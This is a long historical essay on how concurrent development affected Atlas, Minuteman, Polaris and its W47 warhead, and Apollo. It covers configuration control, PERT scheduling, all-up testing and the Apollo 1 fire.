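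A budget official told the subcommittee that moving the work had made the operation more efficient, but GAO had reached the opposite view on Thor. Thor missiles arrived in Florida without necessary modifications, and workers there spent an average of four months on each one before launch. The auditors believed the work would have been faster and cheaper at the factory, which had the tools, parts and trained people.

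### Golden Ram

The Air Force responded to the failed launches with a repair program called Golden Ram. It gave every SAC missile unit simpler documents and procedures and put the crews through intensive training. The program also exposed and corrected hundreds of shortcomings in the missile and its maintenance.

The San Diego Air & Space Museum says the program lasted nine months, from November 1960 through August 1961, while the Department of Defense history calls it a one-year exercise. The two accounts may start at different points, because SAC's failed launches began before the board proposed the program. Schriever would not consider it finished until Atlas had made five successful launches in a row, the last two by SAC crews with no help from Convair.

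Atlas probably did improve, since five straight successes would be unlikely if its reliability were below 55 percent, just as five straight failures would be unlikely if it were above 45 percent. But the test was fairly weak, because the program could keep launching until it got five successes in a row, and a missile that works 70 percent of the time will do that in about one of every six attempts at five launches. Two unassisted launches are also little evidence of how crews at a dozen bases would perform.

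Experience also seems to have helped Thor, a liquid-fueled missile with engines from the same family as Atlas's, which had gone into service earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Schriever told Congress in July 1961 that Thor had succeeded in 23 of 26 launches since its shakedown period, or 88 percent. The numbers for space launches are small, but they show no sign of improvement, even with expert launch crews. Gerrity's office counted eight booster failures in 61 space launches up to April 1961, with one in the first third of the series, three in the second and four in the last.

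The repair also took a lot of effort. Gen. Thomas Power, the SAC commander, warned that the Air Force could not "stand another Golden Ram". The obvious way to avoid another was to keep faults and unrecorded changes from reaching the launch sites.

### How configuration control works

Configuration control is a formal system that records exactly what each unit contains and approves every change to it. Aircraft makers already used a simpler version, the design freeze, in which engineers stopped changing the design on a set date so that the factory could build it. Any later change needed a formal request. Boeing, which assembled and tested Minuteman, had developed the idea further in its aircraft work. The Air Force applied configuration control to Minuteman in the fall of 1959 and then to the other missiles. Johnson's account of the system can be summarized in five steps.

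1. Engineers fix a baseline. They write down the technical requirements, the drawings and the parts that make up the current design, and give each item a number and a name.
2. Anyone who wants a change submits a request that describes it. Managers soon required the request to include the added cost and delay, and rejected it if those were missing.
3. A change board reviews the request. Each group that the change might affect has a member on the board, so the ripple effects come out before anyone acts. If a power engineer wants to go from 5 volts to 7, everyone whose equipment uses that power has to agree to change too.
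4. The board approves or rejects the change. If it approves, the government amends the contract and commits itself to paying. If it rejects the change and the contractor goes ahead anyway, the contractor bears the cost.
5. The change goes into the drawings, the hardware, the factory processes and the launch procedures, and the records show which missiles have it.

Step 4 prevented a repeat of 1956, when the contracts no longer matched the work. Step 5 dealt with the missiles that did not match their drawings. With a record of the parts in each missile, an officer who learns of a faulty gyroscope can look up which missiles contain it instead of having them opened and checked, as the Air Force was still doing at Vandenberg in 1963.

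Johnson is not certain whether Boeing or Col. Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, first thought of attaching a cost to every change. Phillips quickly saw the method's value and later took it to NASA's Apollo program. Attaching costs turned an engineering tool into a way to control spending, since a manager could add up the approved changes and see where the budget was heading. Johnson grants that the procedure was costly, and it must have slowed small corrections.

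The Atlas change board began work late, with missile 33D, which flew on 29 September 1960. By then SAC had already taken over the first full squadron, at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

The Air Force wrote these practices into its 375 series of regulations, which it revised in February 1962. The regulations divided a weapon's life into conception, acquisition and operation phases, and defined the duties of the program director and the program office, the staff responsible for one weapon. By then Schriever headed the command that bought all Air Force weapons, and he was applying the missile program's methods to its other weapons. Contractors had faced little of this before. In 1960 Rudolph Furrer, the Pentagon's special assistant for reliability, observed that until very recently companies had worked without any reliability clause in their contracts.

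### What Minuteman gained

Minuteman had a simpler design. Phillips told the subcommittee that solid-fuel engines needed no plumbing, valves or pipes, so the program could achieve reliability earlier or at less cost. Stumpf adds that the missile responded almost instantly and cost much less to maintain than Atlas or Titan I. Two people in an underground center could operate ten missiles.

Minuteman also had configuration control well before its first flight. Johnson says the program came in on schedule and at cost, and he credits configuration control and the solid fuel. The Department of Defense history disputes the cost claim because Minuteman's costs grew. The program stayed under its cost ceiling, but the Pentagon had raised that ceiling.

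A short schedule also affected Minuteman. Phillips expected improved electronic components to reach the missiles only at about the second wing, after the Air Force had installed the first 150 of a planned 600. Asked why they could not come sooner, he said the reason was time. The program planned to put its first ten missiles on duty in October 1962, 20 months after the first flight, compared with 28 months for Atlas. The Air Force was overlapping the program's phases at least as tightly as it had with Atlas. But it made improving missiles in service a routine part of the program, so late corrections no longer required an emergency effort like Golden Ram.

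### Silo fires and retirement

Better paperwork could not remove the hazard of liquid oxygen. It boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could not store it in the Atlas and had to pump about 18,600 gallons into the missile in under five minutes before each launch. Neufeld explains that a chance spark could then set off an explosion. In March 1960, an Atlas blew up during propellant loading at Vandenberg and wrecked its test site.

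The Atlas F stood in an underground silo, which protected it from attack but confined any fire. Explosions and fires destroyed two silos near Roswell, New Mexico, on 13 February and 9 March 1964, and a third in Oklahoma on 14 May. On 3 April 1964, more than two and a half years after Golden Ram ended, a training launch of an Atlas F at Vandenberg failed because of a stuck valve. According to *SM-65 Atlas Inter-Continental Ballistic Missile System 1956-1965*, one engine did not start, and the missile fell over and exploded.

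In March 1961, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara listed the retirement of Atlas as a question for study. He told Congress that its 40,000 parts, many of them delicate electronics, overburdened the crews who maintained and operated the missile. Neither Atlas nor Titan I could meet SAC's required reaction time of 15 minutes. All thirteen Atlas squadrons were operational by Christmas 1962, and the Air Force began taking them off alert in May 1964. By mid-March 1965 it had stood down all but one squadron, which it deactivated in April 1966. Some of the silos had been in service for about two years.

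The Air Force scrapped 41 of the E and F models before realizing that the rest could launch satellites. It kept 95 of them, along with all the D models. Johnson reports that Atlas, Titan and Thor launchers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time from the mid-1960s onward. Preparing one rocket for a chosen day is easier than keeping missiles ready for years, but the record still shows that Atlas was not a hopeless design.

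### Which faults came from overlap

Some of the failures would have happened under any schedule. Atlas had forty thousand parts, many of them new, and some failed at random until suppliers improved them. Liquid oxygen was dangerous no matter how long engineers tested it, and no air force had ever trained people to keep intercontinental missiles on alert.

Comparing Thor with the Army's Jupiter roughly separates the two causes, because they were contemporary missiles with similar engines. The Air Force accelerated Thor's flight tests while the ground test stand ran ten months late, so flights began 16 months before engineers could fire a complete missile while holding it down. The Army fired every Jupiter on the ground before flying it. GAO found that Jupiter had better flight results and that its missiles flew within a month of reaching Florida. The Army's engineers had more experience with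 rockets, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably came from the order in which each program did its tests.

Several Atlas faults clearly came from concurrency. Had Convair finished the design first, early squadrons would not have needed upgrading to match later ones, no missiles would have been left with old pumps or gyroscopes after the factory switched to new ones, and crews would have trained from settled manuals. SAC was also preparing bases before the missile was proven. According to *The 6555th*, the Air Force completed the first operational launch site at Vandenberg months before the D model succeeded in its tests at Cape Canaveral.

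The Air Force had knowingly accepted much of this unreliability. Gerrity told the subcommittee that a program went ahead as long as reliability in tests was roughly 70 percent or better, while engineers worked out the detailed problems. Gen. Thomas White had written years earlier, as the Air Force's second-ranking officer, that the first ICBMs would probably have "certain marginal technical features". Gen. Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC before Power, expected the early missiles to be worth more for their "political and psychological value" than for destroying targets. For that purpose, a force with 11 working missiles out of 27 was useful as long as the Soviet Union could not tell which ones worked.

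Golden Ram suggests that much of the trouble was avoidable even on the same schedule. In about a year it markedly improved reliability through better documents, training and many small corrections, with the same basic missile. The Air Force could have written the manuals and kept the change records from the start without delaying deployment by a year. Minuteman's managers, for example, set up their change board before the first flight.

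## Polaris and the choice to deploy a limited first version

The Air Force put Atlas on alert and then spent about a year repairing it. The Navy developed Polaris during the same years and overlapped its work at least as much, but it also lowered its requirements for the first missile and scheduled better versions to follow. This worked well for the missile, because the Navy knew how far the first version fell short, but badly for the warhead, because the Navy did not know that many of the warheads would fail to explode.

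### From Jupiter to Polaris

President Eisenhower had limited the country to developing two ICBMs and two intermediate-range missiles (about 1,500 nautical miles, or 2,800 km), and the Pentagon assigned all four to the Air Force and the Army. The Navy could take part only by joining another service's program, so in November 1955 it created the Special Projects Office under Rear Adm. William Raborn to put the Army's Jupiter on ships. Few people thought this could become a practical naval weapon, according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, a history from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the program. Jupiter was 65 feet long and used liquid oxygen, which is dangerous aboard a ship and even more dangerous inside a submerged submarine.

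Raborn wanted a solid-fuel missile, which crews could store for years and fire immediately. In early 1956 Lockheed and Aerojet sketched one called Jupiter-S, which weighed 162,000 pounds and carried Jupiter's heavy warhead. Wertheim, then a young officer in Raborn's office, recalls in *The Development and Evolution of the FBM System* that the plan called for an enormous submarine that would have held only four of these missiles and surfaced to fire them.

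The missile was heavy because of its warhead. At a Navy study on submarine warfare in the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller asked why the Navy was designing a 1965 weapon around a 1958 warhead. He said his laboratory at Livermore, California, could make a much lighter one-megaton warhead within five years.

Adm. Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked Raborn for a quick assessment. Separate teams studied the missile, launcher, guidance, navigation, test instruments and submarine. Wertheim led the re-entry body team, which in three months cut the payload on paper from 3,500 pounds to less than 850. The resulting missile, Polaris, weighed 28,000 pounds, about a sixth as much as Jupiter-S, and could stand upright inside a submarine's hull. In December 1956 the Secretary of Defense let the Navy leave the Jupiter program and build Polaris.

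A study group had until March 1957 to settle the outer limits of the system, such as the missile's size and weight, so that the teams could design their parts at the same time. The planners considered as many as 128 missiles per submarine. They settled on 16 as a compromise, because carrying more made each missile cheaper to keep at sea, while carrying fewer made the submarine easier to build and gave the Navy more flexibility in using it.

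The Navy had a navigation problem that the Air Force did not. Surveyors can measure the position of a launch pad, but a submarine's crew has to work out its position at sea, and any error shifts the missile's impact point by about the same distance. In March 1958 scientists at the Johns Hopkins laboratory realized that a submarine could find its position from a satellite's radio signal, because the signal's frequency shifts as the satellite passes. That idea became the Transit system, which did not enter regular service until 1964. The first crews had to rely on other methods, and by 1962 Pentagon officials were asking whether crews on patrol knew their positions accurately enough.

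### Asking less of the first missile

By 1957 the office had planned two missiles. Polaris A was an interim version to test the technology. It was to reach 1,200 nautical miles, launch only from the surface, and be ready by January 1963. Polaris B, the intended weapon, was to reach 1,500 nautical miles, launch from underwater as well, and be ready by January 1965.

An outside review that July found Polaris A on track and Polaris B uncertain. Polaris B's longer range required a more powerful propellant than any that existed, and its hotter exhaust might destroy the nozzles and steering gear. The reviewers recommended funding a backup that used a different family of propellants.

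Three months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the Pentagon told the Navy to hurry. The office made the interim missile the first weapon and renamed it A-1, renamed Polaris B the A-2, and added a third missile, the A-3. The new target dates come from Watson, and the actual dates come from Watson and Wertheim.

| Version | Range | Target date after Sputnik | First deployed | First submarine |
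| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-1 | 1,200 nautical miles (2,200 km) | June 1961 | 15 November 1960 | *George Washington* |
| A-2 | 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 km) | April 1962 | Mid-1962 | *Ethan Allen* |
| A-3 | 2,500 nautical miles (4,600 km) | Mid-1964 | September 1964 | *Daniel Webster* |

Wertheim writes that schedule had "overriding priority" on the A-1. The Navy accepted less range, a lower warhead yield and lower reliability than its goals for 1965. It did not give up underwater launch, which it even added to the interim design. A submarine that had to surface before firing would have lost much of the concealment that justified putting missiles on submarines. Short range was easier to accept, though it forced submarines to patrol a smaller area of sea closer to the Soviet Union. Ignoring land, the area from which a missile can reach a target grows with the square of its range,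 so the A-3 gave submarines more than four times as much room to hide as the A-1.

The A-2 was a cautious improvement. Engineers lengthened the A-1's first stage by 30 inches and kept its proven propellant and its jetevators, metal rings that steered the missile by swinging into the exhaust to deflect it. They put nearly all the new technology in the second stage, which got a light fiberglass case, a more powerful propellant and nozzles that rotated to steer. Tests had shown that the hotter exhaust cracked the jetevators and left a buildup of particles that jammed them. The new second stage came from the backup effort that the reviewers had recommended in 1957. The office began supporting it in June 1958 and adopted it in early 1959. The A-2 first flew successfully on 10 November 1960, five days before the A-1 went to sea.

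Cost also favored this approach. The Special Projects Office's *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961) put a submarine at $106.5 million and its sixteen missiles at $17.9 million. It assumed that a submarine would last fifteen years and need new missiles every five. The Navy could therefore buy an inferior first missile and later replace it without replacing the submarine, provided that later missiles fitted the same launch tubes. The Air Force had a harder time with Atlas because each new model also needed different launch sites.

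When program officials discussed moving the A-3 into the first submarines ahead of schedule, some warned that crews would be giving up a missile that had been fired many times for one that had barely entered service. The Navy later refitted those submarines with the A-3.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says that the *George Washington* sailed five years ahead of the original schedule. This overstates the gain because it compares the interim missile, the A-1, with the date set for the full weapon. Compared with the targets set for each missile in 1957, the A-1 was about two years early and the A-2 about two and a half.

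### A submarine with a new middle

The Navy got its first missile submarine early by converting an attack submarine, the *Scorpion*, that a shipyard was already building. Wertheim reports that the builders inserted a 133-foot section into the hull for the missiles and their launchers, and the *Scorpion* became the *George Washington*. The Navy already understood the nuclear power plant and hull design, so the new engineering was mostly in the added section and the equipment for navigating and firing.

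Missile testing overlapped with this work. According to Wertheim, the program could meet its schedule only by doing everything in parallel, including paying for alternative designs and releasing designs to production long before testing was complete. Six test missiles failed before one flew out of sight of the launch area at Cape Canaveral, and only 5 of the first 17 flew as planned. Atlas had succeeded in 10 of its first 25 flights. Wertheim believes that modern rules would probably have led to the program's cancellation.

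The *George Washington* launched two missiles from underwater on 20 July 1960. On 15 November it left Charleston, South Carolina, on patrol with sixteen armed missiles, just under four years after the Secretary of Defense approved the program.

### PERT

With so many jobs under way at once, the office needed a way to tell which delays would hold up the whole program. It used PERT, which first stood for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The 1959 paper that introduced it, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, describes a program as a network of events, such as "first motor delivered", joined by the activities that lead from one event to the next. The people responsible for each activity estimated how long it would take, and a computer used the estimates to calculate the program's schedule.

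Each activity gets three estimates, an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. PERT combines them as follows:

- Expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
- Variance = ((*b* − *a*) / 6)²

The variance measures how uncertain the time is. It is the square of the standard deviation, which the formula sets at one-sixth of the gap between the best and worst cases.

Suppose engineers have to test a new steering nozzle. They think the test could take 4 weeks, will most likely take 6, and might take 14 if a lot goes wrong. The expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks. The variance is (10 / 6)², or about 2.8, and the standard deviation is about 1.7 weeks. The expected time is a week longer than the most likely time because the test could take up to 8 weeks longer than the most likely time but at most 2 weeks less.

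To forecast when the program will finish, planners find the critical path, the chain of dependent activities that takes longest, and add up its expected times and variances. Suppose the other activities on the nozzle's path add 33 weeks and a variance of 13.2. The path should then take 40 weeks, with a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 weeks. If the activities are independent and the total time follows a bell curve, the chance of finishing within 44 weeks is about 84 percent.

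This method is too optimistic for an overlapped program, in which several long chains must all finish together. If the missile, submarine, warhead and navigation system each have an independent 84 percent chance of being ready by week 44, the chance that all four are ready is only about 50 percent. A calculation that follows only the longest chain does not account for this. PERT also depends on honest estimates, and engineers who fear a scolding may leave out the bad cases. Raborn's office apparently tried to prevent that. Wertheim says it encouraged people to bring bad news, although Raborn insisted on calling problems "challenges".

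PERT made the program famous among managers around the world. In *The Polaris System Development*, a study of the program's politics, Sapolsky (1972) concluded that PERT served as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it effectively. Officials in Washington presumably saw less reason to interfere when the program office seemed to be tracking every task by computer.

The dates support him. The 1959 paper was still reporting a trial on one component, difficulties in applying the method, and preliminary results. By then the office had long since fixed the missile's size and decided to deploy the interim version first, so PERT cannot have produced the plan. It may have helped managers keep to the plan during the last year or so, and Wertheim lists automated planning tools among the reasons for success.

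Schriever had protected the Air Force program by getting its approval rules changed. Raborn relied more on reputation and on the support of his chief, Burke. In a letter of December 1955, Burke promised him money and people and offered to take any obstacle straight to the highest level. Burke also warned that the project would disrupt many other projects if the Navy was not careful.

### A warhead promised before it existed

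According to Livermore's own history, Teller had publicly committed the laboratory to a warhead "well beyond proven capability". Harold Brown, who was responsible for part of the design, was less than optimistic. The Navy sized the missile to fit Teller's forecast anyway. If the forecast had been wrong, the Navy would have had to redesign the missile and perhaps the launch tubes. Livermore received the formal assignment only in August 1957, with a target of 1963 for the first version. After Sputnik, the Pentagon wanted the warhead by October 1960.

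The laboratory delivered the W47 warhead on time. It weighed about 720 pounds, but the first model yielded roughly 600 kilotons instead of a megaton. A later model exceeded a megaton.

The trouble came from a safety requirement. In a thermonuclear warhead, chemical explosives set off the first stage, called the primary, which sets off the second. An accident such as a dropped missile might detonate the explosives at a single point. A warhead is "one-point safe" if that produces no significant nuclear yield. Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe when the United States stopped nuclear testing in the fall of 1958, under a moratorium that the Soviet Union also observed until September 1961.

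Without tests, the designers could not develop an inherently safe primary. Instead, they added a mechanical safing device, a strip of neutron-absorbing wire inside the warhead's core that a small motor pulled out during arming. Miller, Brown and Alonso, writing from Livermore in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987), state that such devices were not new and that the designers had "every confidence" in the weapon. Over time, corrosion kept the device from working properly. When technicians sampled stored warheads, many did not finish arming and would have been duds. The number of duds was growing as the warheads aged.

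The W47 had two other faults. Maintenance crews noticed corrosion in the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that splits to release energy. Livermore exploded a unit with simulated corrosion to find out how much was tolerable, and the worst warheads were withdrawn. A separate test showed that radiation from an enemy's antimissile warhead could damage part of the primary, so the designers changed it. They found no workable repair for the safing device, so they replaced the whole primary with one known to be one-point safe and needed another nuclear test to certify it.

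### The live test of 1962

Before this, the Navy had fired only one complete weapon, on 6 May 1962, when the submerged *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris toward Christmas Island in the Pacific. The warhead exploded about 1,000 miles away at 11,000 feet. Livermore's history calls the missile an A-1, while Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history site, calls it an A-2, which seems more likely because the *Ethan Allen* was the first submarine to carry the A-2. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* describes this as the only U.S. test of a strategic nuclear missile from launch to explosion.

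According to Naval Gazing, the warhead worked perfectly even though it had the troublesome safing device. One success is weak evidence about the rest of the stockpile, because the test would have had an even chance of succeeding if half the warheads had been duds. By the usual 95 percent standard, it rules out only a reliability below 5 percent. Technicians had also modified the warhead before the test, so it may not have been typical, and it was younger than the warheads in which the fault later appeared.

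### How many would have failed

Miller and colleagues give the most direct account, but they write only that "a large fraction" of the W47 warheads would have been duds, without giving a number. They had access to the classified record, but they were arguing to Congress that nuclear testing had to continue, and a serious defect helped their case.

Writers most often put the share of defective warheads at 50 to 75 percent, usually citing a 1994 article by John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski on the safety of the later Trident missile. Some accounts say instead that in 1966 officials considered 75 percent of the more powerful model defective, but they give no clear source. These figures could all be right, because the share of duds rose with age and the two models may have differed. They could also all come from one estimate whose details have been lost. The fault clearly affected far more than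 a few warheads, and a share of about half or more is plausible but poorly documented.

If half of a submarine's sixteen warheads were duds, eight would have exploded, assuming every missile flew perfectly. If 75 percent were duds, only four would have exploded, and four missiles aimed at one target would have left a 32 percent chance that none exploded. Planners had no reason to assign extra missiles to make up for duds until technicians sampled the warheads.

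### A failure that nobody could see

In January 1961, two months after the first patrol, the Special Projects Office reported to the Pentagon that Polaris's "range, yield, accuracy and reliability" were assured, citing more than 92 flight tests. The office was arguing for buying Polaris instead of Minuteman, so it presented the evidence as favorably as it could. It also criticized the Air Force for planning to freeze Minuteman's design after only five flights, even though it had released Polaris designs to production before finishing its own tests.

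Those flights could support the claims about the range, accuracy and reliability of the missile itself, but not the claim about yield. The test missiles carried no live nuclear warhead, so a flight on which a real warhead would have failed looked the same as a success.

When a missile blew up over Cape Canaveral, everyone saw it and engineers could look for the cause, as they did with Atlas. Polaris recovered from twelve bad flights out of seventeen this way. The fault in the W47 warhead developed slowly in storage and gave no outward sign, and it could affect every warhead of that design at once. The Soviet Union could not see it either, so the submarines probably still deterred an attack, but American leaders were relying on a weapon much weaker than they believed.

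Specialists disagreed about whether the fault could have been avoided. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a paper also written at Livermore, argues that the W47 entered the stockpile without adequate testing, and that a thoroughly tested weapon does not need further nuclear tests to stay reliable. Miller and colleagues reply that no weapon is thoroughly tested. They point out that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that experts had thought each one adequately tested when it entered service.

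The critics have the stronger argument about the safing device. Livermore used it only because the moratorium prevented the tests needed for a safer design. The Navy could have waited, but that would have delayed the first patrol until after testing resumed in September 1961, probably into 1962 or later. The W47 entered service with a stopgap because of both the moratorium and the hurry to deploy. Miller and colleagues are more convincing about aging in general, because a nuclear test in 1960 would have used a new warhead that had not yet corroded.

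Technicians found the fault by checking whether stored warheads would arm, which did not require a nuclear explosion. Only the replacement primary needed a nuclear test. Regular checks of aging warheads could therefore have revealed the problem sooner, even during the moratorium.

The Navy later tested deployed missiles routinely. Under a program designed by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, it picked deployed submarines at random, converted several of their missiles to a test configuration and had the crews fire them under conditions close to those of war. According to Watson, these firings and data from patrols revealed faults and trends in the deployed force. But the converted missiles carried no live warheads, and after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the Navy could not repeat the *Ethan Allen*'s shot. Confidence in the warheads had to come from underground tests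 and from taking stored warheads apart.

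## Apollo and the decision to test the whole rocket at once

The Navy could send a short-range Polaris to sea and improve it later, but NASA had no useful interim version of a Moon landing. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked for a landing and a safe return by the end of the decade, so the goal and the deadline were both fixed. NASA's managers could still change how they tested, and in 1963 they chose all-up testing, which means flying a complete vehicle with every stage live on the first flight instead of adding one stage at a time.

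### Four jobs under one deadline

Apollo needed a rocket, a spacecraft, a launch site and trained crews, and NASA worked on all four at once. The rocket was the three-stage Saturn V, the largest of the line that began with the V-2. The spacecraft had a command module that housed the crew and brought them back to Earth, a service module with the main engine and supplies, and a lunar module to land two people on the Moon. Astronauts practiced docking and spacewalks on the smaller Gemini spacecraft in 1965 and 1966 while contractors built the Apollo hardware.

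The factories were new too. Von Braun recalls in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the government built a plant at Seal Beach, California, for the second stage, while Douglas moved the third stage to a new center nearby. In Florida, NASA built Launch Complex 39. In May 1966, almost 18 months before the first launch, workers rolled out a full-size stand-in for the Saturn V to check the complex before any real rocket was ready.

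### Mueller's order

Von Braun's engineers had learned from many explosions never to make more than one major change between flights. NASA's 1963 plan followed that rule. The first Saturn V, due in March 1966, would have a live first stage and two inert ones above it. The second, due that July, would have two live stages.

George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963. He told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1998) that he had run the electronics laboratory at Ramo-Wooldridge, which handled guidance and control for the Air Force's ballistic missiles. He quickly concluded that NASA could not reach the Moon by the deadline with step-by-step testing. On 31 October, he told the three center directors in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) that the first Saturn V should fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top.

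Money was part of the reason for all-up testing, and Mueller's memo cites an earlier budget review. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), a senator threatened to vote against President Johnson's tax bill unless NASA's budget fell below $5 billion, and James Webb, NASA's administrator, later described all-up testing as a response to such pressure. The threat may have helped the decision survive, but it can't have caused it, because Mueller sent his order three weeks before Johnson became president.

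The order shocked von Braun's staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Frank Williams, who was close to the discussions, could not remember anyone who thought the idea would work. Others worried about the liquid hydrogen that fueled the upper stages, and most of all about lighting the second stage's five hydrogen engines together. Walter Haeussermann pointed out that nobody knew how to estimate the chance that even the first stage would work on its first flight.

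Mueller's side had a good technical argument for testing all the stages together. Water takes up much less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water-filled dummy upper stages would be shorter than the real one and would bend and vibrate differently. Engineers could fill full-size tanks with hydrogen instead, but then they had little reason not to fire the engines too. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, added that testing stage by stage would mean rebuilding the launch site for every flight.

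Von Braun accepted on 8 November but asked for a fallback. He told Mueller that his team was solidly behind the plan, which was not true. Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's scientists, recalled that Mueller had won them over with a psychological argument rather than a technical one (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2015).

### The Minuteman precedent

The Air Force had already tested a whole rocket at once with Minuteman. On 1 February 1961 the first Minuteman flew with all three stages and its guidance system live, and its nose cone came down in the target area about 4,600 miles away. Titan II, to which NASA traces the method, did not fly until March 1962. The method did not guarantee success, since the first Minuteman launched from a silo exploded in August 1961.

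Arthur Rudolph, the Saturn V's manager and a veteran of the V-2 factory, thought Minuteman was a poor guide for the Saturn V. He showed Mueller models of the two rockets at the same scale and explained how much simpler a solid-fuel missile was. "So what?" Mueller answered. Rudolph's objection was reasonable, and Titan II was a closer match because it burned liquid fuel like the Saturn V. Titan II developed severe lengthwise vibration on repeated launches, a fault that later appeared on the Saturn V.

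### How many flights it saved

Testing the rocket stage by stage would have taken at least four flights: the first stage alone, then two stages, then three, then the whole vehicle with its spacecraft. All-up testing, which flew the whole vehicle from the start, needed at least one. If each failed flight reveals one fault and engineers then fix it for good, each fault adds one flight under either method. All-up testing therefore saves three flights however unreliable the rocket is.

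A failure costs more in an all-up test. If the first stage explodes, the program also loses two live upper stages and a spacecraft instead of dummy stages filled with water. NASA put the cost of the first Saturn V at $135 million and its spacecraft at $45 million.

The actual saving was larger, because NASA also cut the number of repeat flights it wanted before risking a crew.

| Plan | Uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first crew | Flight that lands on the Moon |
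| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Braun's expectation before Mueller | At least 10 | Perhaps the 17th |
| Mueller's official schedule, October 1963 | 6 | Not specified |
| What happened | 2 | The 6th |

Mueller's memo was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It required two successful flights before a crew could fly, and it officially kept the first crewed flight on the seventh launch, with the third as a possibility.

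In 1969 NASA launched Saturn Vs about two months apart. At that pace, the four extra uncrewed flights in Mueller's official schedule would have moved the landing from July 1969 to about March 1970, past the deadline. The time saved is less certain than the number of flights saved, because the second stage lagged behind the rest of the rocket, and under the old plan NASA could have flown the first stage with dummy upper stages before the second stage was ready.

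### Air Force managers and formal reviews

Mueller wanted Samuel Phillips, who had managed Minuteman, to run Apollo. According to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Gen. Samuel C. Phillips* (2019), Schriever agreed to lend Phillips only if NASA made him director of the whole program. Phillips started in January 1964 and asked for more Air Force officers to staff his offices. "Project 55" put 55 of them into Apollo and Gemini, mostly to control schedules, costs and design changes. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Phillips expected NASA's engineers to resist configuration control, his main tool. Johnson reports that von Braun asked Phillips for "a little more flexibility".

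In the mid-1960s NASA also adopted phased planning for new projects. Managers divided a project into preliminary study, definition, design and development, and funded each phase only after reviewing the one before. Johnson sees this as a managers' idea opposed to the military's concurrency, because managers wanted predictable costs while officers wanted to respond quickly to an enemy. Phased planning came too late to govern Apollo, whose main contractors were already at work. Instead, Phillips added six checkpoints to Apollo's overlapping schedule in 1965.

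| Review | When | What reviewers checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary design review | Before detailed design | Whether the basic approach could meet the requirements |
| Critical design review | Before the main release of drawings to the factory | Whether the detailed design was sound |
| First article inspection | When the first flight unit was complete | Whether the hardware matched its drawings |
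| Flightworthiness certification | Before a stage or module left the factory | Whether that unit was finished and tested |
| Design certification | Before a crew flew a new configuration | Whether development was mature enough |
| Flight readiness review | Shortly before launch | Whether the vehicle, launch site and crew were ready |

Each review applied to a particular stage, spacecraft or flight, so the program kept its overlap, with one team building hardware while another was still designing. But a component was not supposed to move on until it had passed its review.

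### The Apollo 1 fire

The reviews worked only if contractors followed the paperwork, and North American Aviation, which built the command and service modules and the Saturn V's second stage, often did not. Time reported that the company had once exceeded a year's budget by $250 million before NASA forced it to cut 3,000 employees. In late 1965 Mueller sent Phillips to investigate.

The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that North American's cost estimate for the second stage had more than tripled and that key tests had slipped by more than a year. Inspectors kept rejecting work, engineers were not following the agreed rules for design changes, and the company was shipping unfinished hardware. Mueller complained in a covering letter that one test stage had arrived needing about 21,000 hours of work, which had since grown to more than 50,000. He had "absolutely no confidence" that the company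 would meet its commitments.

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in a command module on its launch pad in Florida, rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than outside pressure. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove under normal conditions, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from breathing toxic gases.

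The Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's original number, gives an electrical arc as the most probable cause of the fire in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, though it never identified the exact source. It criticized the wiring, the leaks of flammable coolant, and the amount of flammable material in the cabin. The spacecraft had arrived with 113 significant engineering orders undone, and engineers had issued 623 more after delivery. Apollo required officials to complete and sign a list of everything that had to be finished before the test, but they never did, and the test went ahead on an oral agreement.

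Overlap does not fully explain the fire. NASA had used pure oxygen safely on the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blames the failure to see the danger mainly on overconfidence. A slower program could have made the same mistake. But as with the Atlas pumps, the program kept using an old design while engineers had a better one. An improved version of the spacecraft, Block II, was already in development with many of the changes that the board went on to recommend. Webb told the committee that the redesign after the fire included improvements that NASA already knew about but could not have added without a major change to the whole schedule.

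NASA testified that the faults described in the *Phillips Report* had not led to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, pointing out that the spacecraft had been on the production line when Phillips's team visited. Because the ignition source is unknown, nobody can settle the question, but both investigations found poor workmanship and badly recorded changes.

NASA decided that crews would fly only in Block II. It added a quick-opening hatch, sharply restricted flammable materials and set up a flight safety office independent of the program managers. It replaced the pure oxygen used on the ground with a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*.

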